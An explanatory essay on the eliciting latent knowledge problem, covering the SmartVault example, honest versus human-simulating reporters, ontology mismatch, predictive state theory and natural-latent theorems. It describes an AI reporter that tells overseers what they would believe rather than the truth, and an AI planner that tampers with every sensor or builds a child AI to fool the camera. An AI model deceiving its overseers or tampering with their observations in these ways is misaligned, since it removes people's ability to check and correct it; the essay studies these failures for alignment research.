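# Whether a faithful translator of an alien world model must exist or stay simple

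## A predictor, a reporter and two ways to answer

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it has learned about the world, including facts that people cannot check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, set out the problem in December 2021. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) goes through a series of training methods and describes how each could fail. *ARC's first technical report*, which announced that work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. An AI may predict the world very well using internal variables that match no human concept, and an honest translation of those variables may not exist. Even if one does, training may instead produce something simpler that tells people what they would have believed anyway.

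### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary security system called the SmartVault. It is a building that holds a diamond and has so many sensors and actuators that its owner does not know how to operate them all, so an AI operates them. The AI's main part is the predictor, a trained model that takes in a camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera would record next if the system took those actions. People rate predicted footage, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. A search procedure then tries many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage the second model rates highest.

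This loop never checks the diamond itself. The raters see only the footage, so they give the same high rating to actions that stop the thief as to actions that swap the diamond for a convincing fake or feed the camera a picture of an untouched room. The owner could add more cameras to guard against the security system's own actions, which would help up to a point, but a search strong enough to get round one camera may get round several.

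People can avoid this problem if they can extract information from the predictor's latent state, the variables it computes on the way to a forecast. Suppose a robber is about to steal the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows one, and the predictor correctly forecasts what the camera will show. To get that forecast right, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere. If people could use the latent state to answer the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", they would learn that it is gone and could reject the plan, even if nobody understood how the theft worked.

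A reporter is a model that reads the latent state and answers questions about it in human language. In the ARC design it is a second output branch on the predictor and shares all the computation used to work out the situation. To train it, people need scenes whose answers they can trust, so the baseline plan lets a weak AI run the vault. People can follow everything this AI does on video, including its clumsy attempts at tampering. They label those scenes and hope that the reporter will keep answering honestly when a strong AI takes over and they can no longer follow what happens. Paul Christiano, the report's first author, had explained the idea behind this plan in an earlier post, *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. He suggested that translating the AI's world model into ordinary language may be simple enough that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts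 a network's weights during training, will find a reporter that does it.

### Two models of one world

Whether that hope holds depends on what goes on inside the predictor. To keep the problem simple enough to reason about, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the AI and the human each model the world as a Bayes net. This is a diagram of variables, called nodes, joined by arrows. Each node has a rule that gives the probability of its values once the values of the nodes pointing into it are known, and together the rules fix a probability for every complete state of affairs. A node might represent something as broad as whether the diamond is in the room or as fine as the voltage on a wire. To make a forecast, the predictor sets the nodes for the first part of the video and for the actions to their known values, works out how probable each combination of values is for the remaining nodes,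 and reads off the probabilities for the second part of the video. Working back from an observation to its likely causes can be extremely hard, even though drawing a random world from such a net is easy.

ARC doesn't think a trained network is a Bayes net. A real network would mix heuristics, deduction, learning on the fly and methods that have no name yet. The Bayes net picture only has to be coherent, and a predictor could well reason like a Bayes net about some things some of the time. ARC also sees no reason why messier internals would make an honest reporter easier to train.

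The two nets need not contain the same nodes. An ontology is the set of variables or concepts that a person or a model uses to represent the world, and an ontology mismatch occurs when the predictor's variables differ from human concepts. In the standard example, people represent the world as solid objects, while the AI represents it as atoms. Christiano and colleagues find this example useful for illustration but unlikely to occur in practice. They worry far more about messy mismatches, where the AI's variables are not finer or coarser versions of human ones and a person might not recognize them as concepts at all.

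### The direct translator and the human simulator

The human's net might have a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor may instead have one node for every point in space, whose value represents what is at that point. An honest reporter can still answer by searching the points until it finds the diamond, checking which of the human's options those coordinates fall under, and setting the human's node accordingly. The direct translator is a reporter that sets all the human's nodes this way, each as a function of the predictor's nodes.

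The human simulator skips all of that. It takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, runs the human's own net on them, and fills in each node with what a person would conclude after watching. Its answers are therefore the beliefs people would have formed from the screen, whereas the direct translator gives the beliefs they should hold, given what the predictor has inferred. Both terms are still in use. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a proposal for training language models under a range of better and worse oversight, uses them to explain ELK.

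*ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's write-up of a contest for solutions in early 2022, describes a trick that makes the two reporters give different answers. A robber tries to steal the diamond behind a screen that plays a film of the room with the diamond in it. The screen takes a second to go up on the first attempt, half a second on the next, then a quarter, and so on. For nine attempts the camera catches the screen on its way up, so any viewer can see the trick, and both reporters answer that the diamond is gone. On the tenth attempt the screen goes up entirely between two frames, and the viewer sees a quiet room. The direct translator still answers that the diamond is gone, because the theft looks much the same as before in the predictor's latent state. The human simulator switches abruptly to "yes, it is on the pedestal", because a viewer would now believe that.

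A training set of scenes that people can follow contains attempts like the first nine but none like the tenth. The two reporters give identical answers on that set, so they get the same loss, the error score that training tries to lower. If the labellers sometimes make mistakes, the simulator gets a lower loss than the translator, because it copies the mistakes and the translator does not. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume perfect labels, reasoning that the problem looks hard enough without errors.

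Theorems now support both parts of this. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) represent the training environment as a causal diagram with nodes for the hidden fact, the agent's answer and the evaluator's feedback. They replace the human simulator with an "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer the evaluator, human or not, thinks most likely. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training and the pattern of those mistakes is learnable, then every agent that performs optimally across all conditions is the evaluation simulator. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between equally capable agents may still produce the simulator, though this result does not establish how likely that is.

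Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the agent share one set of variables, which rules out ontology mismatch. Even then, labels fail to single out the honest reporter. A mismatch adds a reason to expect the dishonest one.

### The same problem in symbols

Christiano had written down the mismatch case in June 2021, half a year before the report, in a post called *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. The human's world model there is W = (S, P, Ω, O). S is a set of trajectories, each a full history of events in human terms. P assigns a probability to each trajectory, Ω is the set of possible observations, such as videos, and O gives the observation that each trajectory would produce. An idealized human who sees the video ω and hears the question q keeps only the trajectories that fit the video and answers from those:

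HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

Answer stands for the ordinary meaning of language. It takes a question and a probability distribution over human trajectories, and returns a reply.

The AI has its own model, W′ = (S′, P′, Ω, O′), which shares the space of observations with W and may share nothing else. Getting from one to the other takes a correspondence map c, which sends each state in S′ to a state in S. It might group small parts into whole objects, or sort plants that the AI classifies in its own way into the human category "tree". An honest reporter does its inference in the AI's model, carries the result across with c, and only then answers:

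IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

HumanAnswer implies a map between the two models as well, though a roundabout one. Turn the AI's state into a video, then ask what a human would infer from the video:

c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

The AI's state s′ appears on the right-hand side only inside O′(s′). Therefore c* gives the same output for any two states that produce the same video, however much they differ otherwise.

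In Christiano's example, the state REAL′ has a cat in the room, while in FAKE′ someone has hacked the camera to show a video of a cat. People know that cameras can be hacked, so the human model has counterparts, REAL and FAKE. The map c sends REAL′ to REAL and FAKE′ to FAKE. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the human's P gives REAL a probability of 0.2 and FAKE a probability of 0.0002, and that no other trajectory produces this video. Conditioning on the video then gives REAL a probability of 0.2/0.2002, or about 0.999. c* outputs this result for both REAL′ and FAKE′ because the video is the same in both.

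Suppose the AI understands something about the events leading up to the video that makes a hack very likely, and its inference gives FAKE′ a probability of 0.95. IntendedAnswer carries the 0.95 over to FAKE and replies that there is probably no cat. HumanAnswer, which doesn't use the AI's 0.95, replies that there almost certainly is one.

Even the correct c loses information. If the AI's model includes bacteria and the human has no such concept, c drops the bacteria and keeps only the fact that Alice is "sick", which then has no explanation in the human's model. Christiano at first expected this loss to be a severe problem. He later tentatively decided it was tolerable, reasoning that events people can't understand do harm only through consequences they can understand.

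### Narrow questions, and a game with one rule that matters

A reporter therefore does not have to teach anyone the AI's concepts. Christiano and colleagues judge it only on narrow questions, which concern plain facts that already mean something to the person asking and have answers that would be unambiguous to anyone who knew what had happened. This way, a failure can't be blamed on vagueness. Suppose an AI represents the world as constantly changing physical fields, and someone asks it whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago. If a thief has taken the chair and left a lookalike, then "it is the same chair, and it has been there all along" is wrong, whatever the AI uses in place of the concept of a chair. Suppose instead that the AI has assembled a red, edible object atom by atom on a plate. Whether that is really a strawberry has no clear answer, so ARC does not count either answer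 against the reporter.

ARC evaluates training methods with a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a method, and the breaker replies with a test case describing how the predictor and the people labelling its videos might work. The builder says what reporter they hope to get in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the method could produce instead. In the report's first round, the builder proposes training on easy scenes, and the breaker replies with a case where the predictor and the people use different Bayes nets. The builder hopes to get the direct translator, and the breaker points out that the method could produce the human simulator.

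The builder can still contest the test case by asking for more detail and then showing that the scenario is inconsistent, or that the method would find the good reporter after all. Arguing that the scenario is improbable doesn't help, because ARC wants methods that work however a future model works internally. One valid counterexample therefore defeats the method, and the builder has to propose a new one.

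The breaker also has a burden of proof. A counterexample must be a case in which the model understands the question and knows the right answer, but gives a plainly wrong one. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal definition of when a model knows the right answer. They rely on informal signs, mainly that the system correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event but says the event did not happen. They think nobody would seriously dispute the judgment in the cases found so far.

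The contest used the same rules. The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 for proposals that it judged to overcome every counterexample it had already listed. Its write-up groups the main types of proposal by the further counterexamples that defeat them.

### The argument, premise by premise

With these pieces in place, the worst-case argument is short.

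1. Both reporters fit the labels. Wherever people can judge a scene correctly, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answer.
2. The human model sets the simulator's cost. Specifying the simulator takes the human's net, a way of doing inference in it and a way of reading the predicted footage, and none of this has to grow when the predictor does.
3. The translator's cost grows with the ontology mismatch, and nobody has found a ceiling for it.
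4. Between two reporters that fit the labels equally well, training picks the cheaper one.

It follows that with a large enough mismatch, training produces the human simulator.

The argument depends most on the third premise, which has the least support. Christiano and colleagues write only that there is "no obvious upper bound" on how complicated direct translation could become. They grant that their own illustration, which adds ever more layers of physics between the AI's variables and the human's, could not go on forever in a finite world. In *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano compared the description lengths of the two reporters and then remarked that "the whole argument feels kind of shaky". The fourth premise is also an assumption, which holds if the developers add a penalty on complexity and the penalty works as intended. According to the report,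 it is not obvious what plain gradient descent would settle on. The breaker only needs the failure to be possible, but the argument would need much more support as a forecast about real systems.

All four premises presuppose that a direct translator exists. Christiano and colleagues admit in a footnote that they cannot say precisely what its functions should do "or even why we should expect them to exist". Their intuition is that both nets predict well because each corresponds to reality in some way, so a translation should be able to go from the predictor's net to reality and from there to the human's. They avoid needing a general answer by choosing test cases in which the right translation is clear. If some predictor's variables had no faithful translation, making training disfavor the simulator would not help, since there would be no honest reporter to select instead.

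There may also be more than one translator. Both c and c* turn the AI's states into human ones, and Christiano concedes that it may be hard to tell which is "correct" by looking at the two maps in isolation. Other maps are candidates too, because any map that leads to the same answers as c on the labelled scenes fits the labels equally well, whatever it does on the rest.

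## When no faithful translator exists

An honest reporter might not exist for several reasons. The predictor's latent state may not determine the fact a human asks about, or working out the fact from that state may take more computation than anyone has available. Or the functions we can find may return the answers people expect, which are not always true.

### Whether the latent state settles the fact

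A latent state determines a fact if no two possible situations share a state but differ in the fact. A function can then map each state to the fact's value. If even one pair of situations breaks this rule, no reporter can be right in both, because it receives the same input and gives the same answer.

The conditional entropy turns this yes-or-no test into a matter of degree:

H(fact | state) = − Σ P(fact, state) log₂ P(fact | state)

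The sum runs over all combinations of fact and state. It equals the average number of bits that someone who knows the state is still missing about the fact. It is zero exactly when the function exists, if we ignore situations with zero probability.

Suppose there are four equally likely situations in the SmartVault, and two predictors, one detailed and one simpler, both forecast the later footage perfectly. The letters and numbers stand for the predictors' latent states.

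| Situation | Diamond in the vault? | Later footage | Detailed predictor | Thrifty predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | yes | diamond on pedestal | 1 | a |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | no | diamond on pedestal | 2 | a |
| A thief leaves nothing | no | empty pedestal | 3 | b |
| The lights fail | yes | darkness | 4 | c |

Before anyone reads a state, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, so the uncertainty is one bit. The detailed predictor's state removes all of that uncertainty. Half the time, the thrifty predictor is in state a, where both answers are still equally likely, so H(fact | state) is ½ × 1 = 0.5 bits. Even the best possible reporter for the thrifty predictor gets one situation in four wrong.

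The average can be falsely reassuring. Suppose only one in a hundred cases of state a involves a fake. The uncertainty within that state falls to about 0.08 bits, and a reporter that always answers "yes" is right there 99 times out of 100. But it is wrong about every fake, and the owner wanted to hear about the fakes.

Some of the missing information may never have reached the predictor. If nothing in the early footage or the actions bears on how a hidden coin lands, no predictor can determine the result, and an honest reporter can only give a probability. The predictor received the rest of the missing information and discarded it, and the difference H(fact | state) − H(fact | inputs) measures how much. If the planned actions in the example reveal which of the four situations will follow, the inputs determine the fact, and the thrifty predictor discarded the full half bit.

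### Whether anyone can afford to compute it

Christiano and colleagues require a model with a reporter attached to run in about the same time as the original model, and training it to take a similar amount of computation. A function that exists in theory but exceeds these limits is no use to them.

Suppose the camera films a thief's laptop with an encrypted message on its screen. The latent state may include every character of the ciphertext, and if only one key yields readable text, those characters determine the message. H(fact | state) is then zero, yet no reporter could decrypt the message in time. Christiano and colleagues mention encrypted text as something an AI would lack the compute to decode, and they note that both the direct translator and the human simulator could fail in such a case. If the predictor had somehow obtained the key and used the decrypted message to forecast the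 thief's next move, the message would be in its latent state and the reporter could read it there. The computation needed for translation therefore depends on how much of the work the predictor has already done.

The same is true of the thrifty predictor. If the reporter can read the network's earliest activations, which may be little more than a copy of the inputs, it can recover the lost half bit. But it would then have to follow the plan and work out the theft on its own. It would be a stretch to call this translation, because the reporter would be doing the inference that people hoped to get from the predictor.

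### Whether the answers are true

Some function from latent states to human answers always exists, because the human simulator is one, and its answers perfectly match what humans expect. Whether such a function exists is an interesting question only when its answers must be correct, which requires a fact that determines the correct answer.

A faithful translator may not exist because the human concept is defective. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that explains flu by viruses while its overseers explain it by miasma, or bad air. If ten guests fall ill after a party, and miasma is the overseers' only explanation for such clusters, the overseers would want the reporter to say that miasma was present, since something real causes the pattern. If a poisoner made the guests ill, the reporter should say there was no miasma, even though the overseers would infer it. Christiano and colleagues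 would not accept a miasma case as a counterexample, because the overseers' model is too limited to support unambiguous statements. But if no translator can report where the diamond is, the cause is not a defect in the concept of a diamond.

### Predictors that manage without the fact

A predictor may never track a fact that makes no difference to its forecasts. It may also forecast from regularities at a higher level than the one people ask about. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-range predictions from alien principles of sociology which never refer to individuals' beliefs or preferences. They think a translation to individuals is still possible, since such an AI ought to be good at predicting what individual people say.

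Whether a world model carries information about individuals depends on what it has learned to predict. Predicting what individuals say requires such information, but predicting only the size of crowds does not. Suppose a model's latent state contains the forecast that 60 percent of a town will join a strike, but nothing specific to Alice, who lives there. Given that state, the uncertainty about whether Alice will join is about 0.97 bits, close to the 1-bit maximum for a yes-or-no question.

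A better model may also lack familiar concepts because it doesn't need them. Imitative generalization, a strategy in the ARC report, searches for the change to the human's Bayes net that would let people predict best. Christiano and colleagues write that in the worst case, the best net lacks nodes such as "diamond" and "robber", and it is then unclear how people using it could label anything except the observations. The net might instead keep a node but change its meaning, which they consider just as bad, or worse if nobody notices.

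A translator can still exist after a node is lost. A model built from atoms has no diamond node, but the arrangement of the atoms determines where the diamond is. Christiano and colleagues compare the situation to aliens giving us code that simulates our universe. People could watch the simulation run, and the right correspondence with everyday things might be obvious once they found it. A translator is impossible only when the new variables don't determine the old fact, as in the example of Alice and the crowd forecast.

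### How accurate prediction can erase a difference

Computational mechanics, a field on the border of physics and information theory, studies how much of the past a model must store to predict the future. It groups pasts into classes called causal states. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they lead to the same probabilities for everything that may come next:

past ~ past′ exactly when P(future | past) = P(future | past′)

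Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved that under fairly mild conditions the causal states are the unique simplest representation with the greatest possible predictive power. According to *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026), any other representation that predicts as well is a refinement of the causal states, which means it may split them further but cannot merge them. The SmartVault's predictor takes in actions as well as footage, so it needs a version of the theory for processes with inputs, which *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) describes. Applied to the vault, this version merges two histories if they lead to the same footage probabilities whatever actions the system takes next.

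The thrifty predictor's states a, b and c are the causal states of the example. A safe diamond and a perfect fake share a state because no later footage will distinguish them. The word "causal" can mislead here. *Causal blankets* (2020) cautions that when part of a system is hidden, its causal states are only the best predictive states and may not reflect what would happen if someone intervened. This caution applies to the vault because a single camera leaves most of it hidden.

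The theorem concerns the smallest perfect predictor, and a trained network may well keep more information than it needs. Whether a predictor can merge two states also depends on which futures it has to predict. If a jeweller might test the stone on camera, the fake and the diamond lead to different footage, so a perfect predictor has to distinguish them. Owners can therefore make the fact easier to recover by training on longer forecasts or on occasional checks like this. If the checks were rare, training would do little to make a real network distinguish the two, because confusing them would hardly raise its average loss.

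A blog post called *Is ELK enough?*, which writes up joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, describes how a predictor might come to merge the two. In a plan the post calls "going into the matrix", the AI tampers with every sensor so that they all receive whatever they would have recorded had it done nothing. If the tampering is permanent, the physical diamond no longer affects any observation. A "lazy" predictor could then stop tracking it and reuse the same internal variable for the diamond in the false feed, which behaves just as the real one would have. When asked whether the diamond is in the vault, the direct translator reads this variable and answers "yes", even if a thief has since taken the diamond.

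This case can be avoided, because the shortcut is safe only if the predictor has established that the tampering will last, so a translator could truthfully answer the question "Have the sensors been tampered with?" Christiano and colleagues use the same idea when they say that a reporter should be able to tell the ordinary causal explanation of an observation from the alternatives. A fake looks normal only because someone worked to make it look normal, and a predictor that forecasts the footage by following events will have to represent that work at some point.

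In the post's last case, a plan builds a "child AI" smarter than the predictor. The predictor cannot work out what the child will do, only that the footage will end up looking as if nothing had happened, much as a chess amateur can't foresee Magnus Carlsen's moves but can foresee losing to him. The predictor may therefore never represent the tampering, so the owner would have to ask whether the plan builds an AI that could tamper with the sensors. According to the post, some question would have revealed the problem in each case, but the owner must know in advance which one to ask, and the list of such questions may be endless.

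### Networks that predict orbits without forces

These predictors are imaginary, but researchers have looked for something similar in trained networks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict where the planets would go next. Its predictions for systems it had not seen had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

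They then tested whether the network relied on a solar system's Newtonian description, which consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They fine-tuned copies of the network on 100 small data sets whose target values were simple functions of these quantities. A network organized around the Newtonian description should extrapolate in similar ways for systems in similar states. This network often gave similar values for very different states and different values for nearly identical ones.

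In another test, they fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of gravity on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. The same procedure recovered Newton's law all five times when they applied it to a simple model with access to the true state.

The test may explain part of the failure. Gravitational force depends on a planet's mass, but the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so that mass could barely be inferred from the recorded positions. Two of the checks that Vafa and colleagues ran address this problem. In one, they gave the network two true force values from each test system, after which only the planet's distance from its sun could vary. In the other, they trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose motion depends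 on both masses. The formula still came out wrong, with force falling off exponentially with distance.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the result to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own randomly initialized code, so at the start of training the codes for neighbouring positions were no more alike than the codes for distant ones. Liu and colleagues examined the released network and found that the best linear readout of position from these codes reached an R² of only about 0.86, and a network that represents distances this poorly will have trouble learning a law that depends on them.

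They then trained networks on continuous coordinates, added noise to the training data to stop errors from building up, and varied how much history the networks received. With a long history, a network fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued the curve, roughly as Kepler did. When they restricted the network to the immediate past, it developed internal representations of force.

This weakens the case that transformers can't find Newton's variables, but it supports the broader claim that good predictions don't determine which variables a model uses. The same kind of network, trained on the same orbits, learned different variables depending on how much history it was given. A translator from the ellipse-fitting network to forces would still exist. In Liu and colleagues' data the strength of the sun's gravity is constant, so a planet's position alone determines its acceleration.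 The translator would have to calculate the force rather than read it directly from the network.

The board-game tests by Vafa and colleagues come closer to the merging of histories. They trained several kinds of network only on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which two players place tiles on an eight-by-eight board. The transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9 percent of the time. They then fine-tuned it on small sets of boards with arbitrary yes-or-no labels and measured how well it told different boards apart, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.625 for boards with different legal next moves and 0.458 for boards with the same ones. The other networks showed the same pattern. A network fine-tuned to draw the board often got squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

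So the networks tended to treat boards alike if the same moves were legal next, which is a coarser grouping than the causal states. Two boards that allow the same next moves usually allow different moves later, and a network needs information that distinguishes them to keep making legal moves to the end of the game. The networks do seem to have this information. With more fine-tuning data, the pretrained transformer predicted which colour had more tiles with 95.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75.4 percent for an untrained one.

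Vafa and colleagues measured which distinctions a network falls back on when it learns a new task from few examples, which they contrast with probing its activations. Their result is still a problem for someone training a reporter on a limited set of labels. Even if a translator exists, the way the network generalizes may lead the reporter towards a grouping that ignores the fact.

### Whether a predictor can withhold what it never used

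ARC treats most of these cases as outside the problem. A counterexample counts only if the model's latent knowledge includes the right answer, and if the predictor doesn't use a fact, there is no latent knowledge of it to elicit. Christiano and colleagues also accept that the direct translator will be wrong whenever the predictor's own inferences are wrong.

They rely on informal signs that together would make a strong case that the AI knows the answer. The question must be about something definite in the world whose observable effects people roughly understand, and the two answers must differ substantially. The AI must understand how people use the relevant words and answer correctly in cases that people can judge. The fact must matter for the training loss, and some feature of the AI's computation must track the fact reliably and lower the loss because it does so. In the case at hand, the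 AI's output must also score much better in the real world than it would in "some kind of counterfactual" where the wrong answer was the better one.

Whether the predictor counts as knowing something can depend on which alternative this counterfactual uses. Suppose a thief has left a perfect fake, the predictor forecasts a diamond on the pedestal, and the reporter says the diamond is still there. If the alternative is a night with no theft, the footage would have been the same and the forecast would have scored equally well, so by that standard the predictor doesn't know about the theft. But the forecast would have been badly wrong if the vault's defences had stopped the thief in view of the camera, and under that comparison the predictor seems to have known about the theft. Christiano and colleagues don't say which comparison to make. They also say that their signs of knowledge are not necessary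 conditions, so a case that lacks one of them could still count.

This reply guarantees that there is something to translate mainly by definition, because any case that shows all the signs already contains a feature that tracks the fact. The feature may still track the fact imperfectly, and nothing in the list of signs limits how hard it could be to read. In the remaining cases, the goal has changed from telling the owner whether the diamond is in the vault to reporting only what the predictor worked out.

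One argument for settling for the narrower goal, made by a commenter on *Is ELK enough?*, is that although a reporter may give false answers about things the AI doesn't know, the AI can't use those things against people either. The author replied that ARC's design separates the predictor from the planner that chooses the actions, so the planner could be carrying out a harmful plan that the predictor never had reason to work out.

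The commenter imagined a single network in which predicting, planning and reporting share most of the computation, so the reporter can access whatever the planner uses. The author agreed that the examples wouldn't apply to such a system, and concluded that the post amounts to a hardness result for ELK without access to the planner.

The SmartVault's search procedure can also cause harm that no part of the system represents. With the thrifty predictor, guarding the diamond and swapping it for a perfect fake look equally good, and the reporter cannot distinguish them. The search neither favors nor avoids the swap, so it will choose the swap if it finds that plan first. Accurately reporting all the information in the predictor would not prevent this, but training the predictor on futures in which the fake is discovered might.

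ARC leaves open whether a translator exists in general. In footnote 15 of their report, Christiano and colleagues suggest translating from the predictor's net to reality, and then from reality to the human's net. This works only if each of the predictor's states corresponds to a single answer in human terms. State a corresponds both to a world with the diamond in the vault and to a world without it, so this route gives two answers.

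The footnote describes a better philosophical account of this relationship as one possible approach to ELK, but leaves open whether it is needed. ARC planned to work on cases without a clear right answer only after solving the clear ones. A general guarantee of a faithful translator would need assumptions about how both models relate to the world, and several theorems on shared variables start from such assumptions.

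## Theorems on when two world models share variables

Different minds may arrive at the same concepts because some ways of dividing up the world are more useful than others. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. In his account, an abstraction summarizes the information from one chunk of the world that matters far away from it, and people can pick chunks whose summaries are short. He hypothesizes that most human concepts are such summaries, and that a wide range of minds converge on approximately the same ones. A predictor that shared these concepts would have a variable for the diamond, or at least variables from which a reporter could compute where it is.

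Several theorems formalize part of this hypothesis by proving that, under certain conditions on two models, one model's variables are a function of the other's. These theorems are the best theoretical reply to the worry that no faithful translator exists. They don't refute a worst-case argument, though, if some predictor can violate a condition and still forecast well.

### Mediation and redundancy

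*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both assign the same probabilities to two observable parts of the data, X1 and X2, but they explain the data with different hidden variables, or latents. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's. In the SmartVault, Alice is the owner, with latent R, and Bob is the predictor, with latent M. X1 and X2 are the first and second minutes of the upcoming footage.

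Mediation means that the two parts are independent for anyone who knows M:

P(X1, X2 | M) = P(X1 | M) P(X2 | M)

For example, early rolls of a die with an unknown bias help people guess later rolls because they give clues to the bias, but they don't help someone who already knows the bias.

Redundancy means that each part on its own is enough to work out R. There are two functions, f1 and f2, such that

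R = f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1

In a picture of a bike, the bike's colour is redundant if any small patch of it reveals the colour.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that satisfies both conditions a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is close to being one. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and chunks that are far apart are nearly independent once the temperature is known.

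Their central theorem is that a redundant latent R is a function of any latent M that mediates. The proof is short when there are two parts, X1 and X2. Given any value of M, X1 and X2 are independent, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are independent too. But both of these equal R, and a variable can only be independent of itself if it never varies. R therefore has a single value for each value of M, which makes it a function of M.

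Redundancy is also necessary. Bob might use X1 itself as his latent, since X1 trivially mediates between X1 and X2, or he might use X2. For Alice's guarantee to cover every mediator Bob could choose, her latent must be a function of X1 alone and also a function of X2 alone. To count as natural, her latent must also mediate between X1 and X2, which Wentworth and Lorell assume it does. As a commenter in the online discussion of *Natural Latents* pointed out, a constant would qualify without this assumption, because it is a function of everything.

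Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one exists only if X1 and X2 each determine the same quantity and are independent once its value is known.

### When the conditions hold only roughly

The conditional mutual information I(X1; X2 | M) measures, in bits, how much X1 still reveals about X2 to someone who knows M. It is zero when M mediates exactly. If R is exactly redundant, then

H(R | M) = I(f1(X1); f2(X2) | M) ≤ I(X1; X2 | M)

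The equality holds because both functions give R, and the information a variable carries about itself is its entropy. The inequality holds because applying a function to each of X1 and X2 cannot increase the information they share. So if the predictor's latent explains all but a tenth of a bit of the information shared by the two minutes of footage, the best translator lacks at most a tenth of a bit about R.

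Redundancy may be approximate too. Suppose that either part alone leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about R. Wentworth and Lorell prove that

H(R | M) ≤ I(X1; X2 | M) + 2ε

They work through an example in which Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. M is the bias, and R is the median of the first batch, that is, whether heads or tails came up more often. The flips are independent given the bias, so the first term is zero. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about R, mostly from coins that are nearly fair. The bound is therefore about 0.12 bits, so someone who knows only the bias can nearly always tell which side came up more often in the first batch. Tracking the two redundancy errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own median exactly.

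### Appearances translate, and the diamond may not

The earlier vault example shows what the theorem covers. It has four equally likely situations: nothing happens, a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake, a thief takes the diamond and leaves nothing, or the lights fail. Suppose each minute of the later footage is enough to show whether the pedestal seems to hold a diamond, is empty, or is in darkness.

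Let R be this appearance. Because R is redundant, the latent of any predictor that mediates must determine it. The thrifty predictor's states a, b and c determine it, as do the detailed predictor's four states. Take a sloppier predictor that merges the empty pedestal and the darkness into one state, which occurs half the time. Within that state, the two minutes still match because both show an empty pedestal or both are dark, so each gives one bit of information about the other. I(X1; X2 | M) is therefore ½ × 1 = 0.5 bits. The uncertainty about R given M is also 0.5 bits, so this predictor is exactly at the theorem's limit.

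Now let R be whether the diamond is in the vault. The owner starts with one bit of uncertainty about R. Seeing either minute of footage leaves 0.5 bits, because the fake looks like the real thing. Even if the predictor mediates perfectly, the bound is 0 + 2 × 0.5 = 1 bit, which equals the initial uncertainty, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the diamond. It allows both the detailed predictor, which leaves no uncertainty about R, and the simpler one, which leaves half a bit.

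The same thing happens with any fact that the footage doesn't determine. If R is redundant, anyone who can compute f1 can read R from the first minute of footage. A translator can therefore have the predictor turn its latent into footage and then apply f1, which is essentially Christiano's roundabout map c*. For redundant facts that map is correct, and a human simulator that can compute f1 gives honest answers. The human simulator and an honest reporter differ on facts that are not redundant, such as whether the diamond is safe after someone has fooled every sensor.

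The recipe also limits the translator's size for redundant facts, since it needs only the predictor's own forecasting step and f1. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem sets no such limit. It establishes that a function exists and how much uncertainty it leaves, but not how much computation it requires, and f1 may itself require a great deal. If both minutes of footage show the same encrypted message, its content can be formally redundant although nobody can read it. Wentworth and Lorell suggest informally that systems which predict through a narrow channel will tend to represent natural latents, because these are the smallest variables that mediate. That would make translation easier, but a large network may have no channel narrow enough to have this effect.

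A defender of the theorem can choose different parts. A theft leaves traces in many places, so X1 might be footage of the corridor and X2 the reading of a scale under the pedestal. "The diamond was stolen" could be redundant across those two even if the camera on the pedestal shows nothing wrong. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem requires the agents to agree on only two parts of the world. This choice would help against a thief who fools one camera, but not against the plan in *Is ELK enough?*, where the AI replaces every feed with what the sensors would have recorded anyway.

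The parts could instead be places, such as the pedestal and the thief's bag. In a simple theft, the contents of either would be enough to tell where the diamond is. But a predictor trained on footage is never scored on the contents of a bag the camera can't see. Its model may therefore assign no probabilities to those contents, which would leave the owner's probabilities with none to match.

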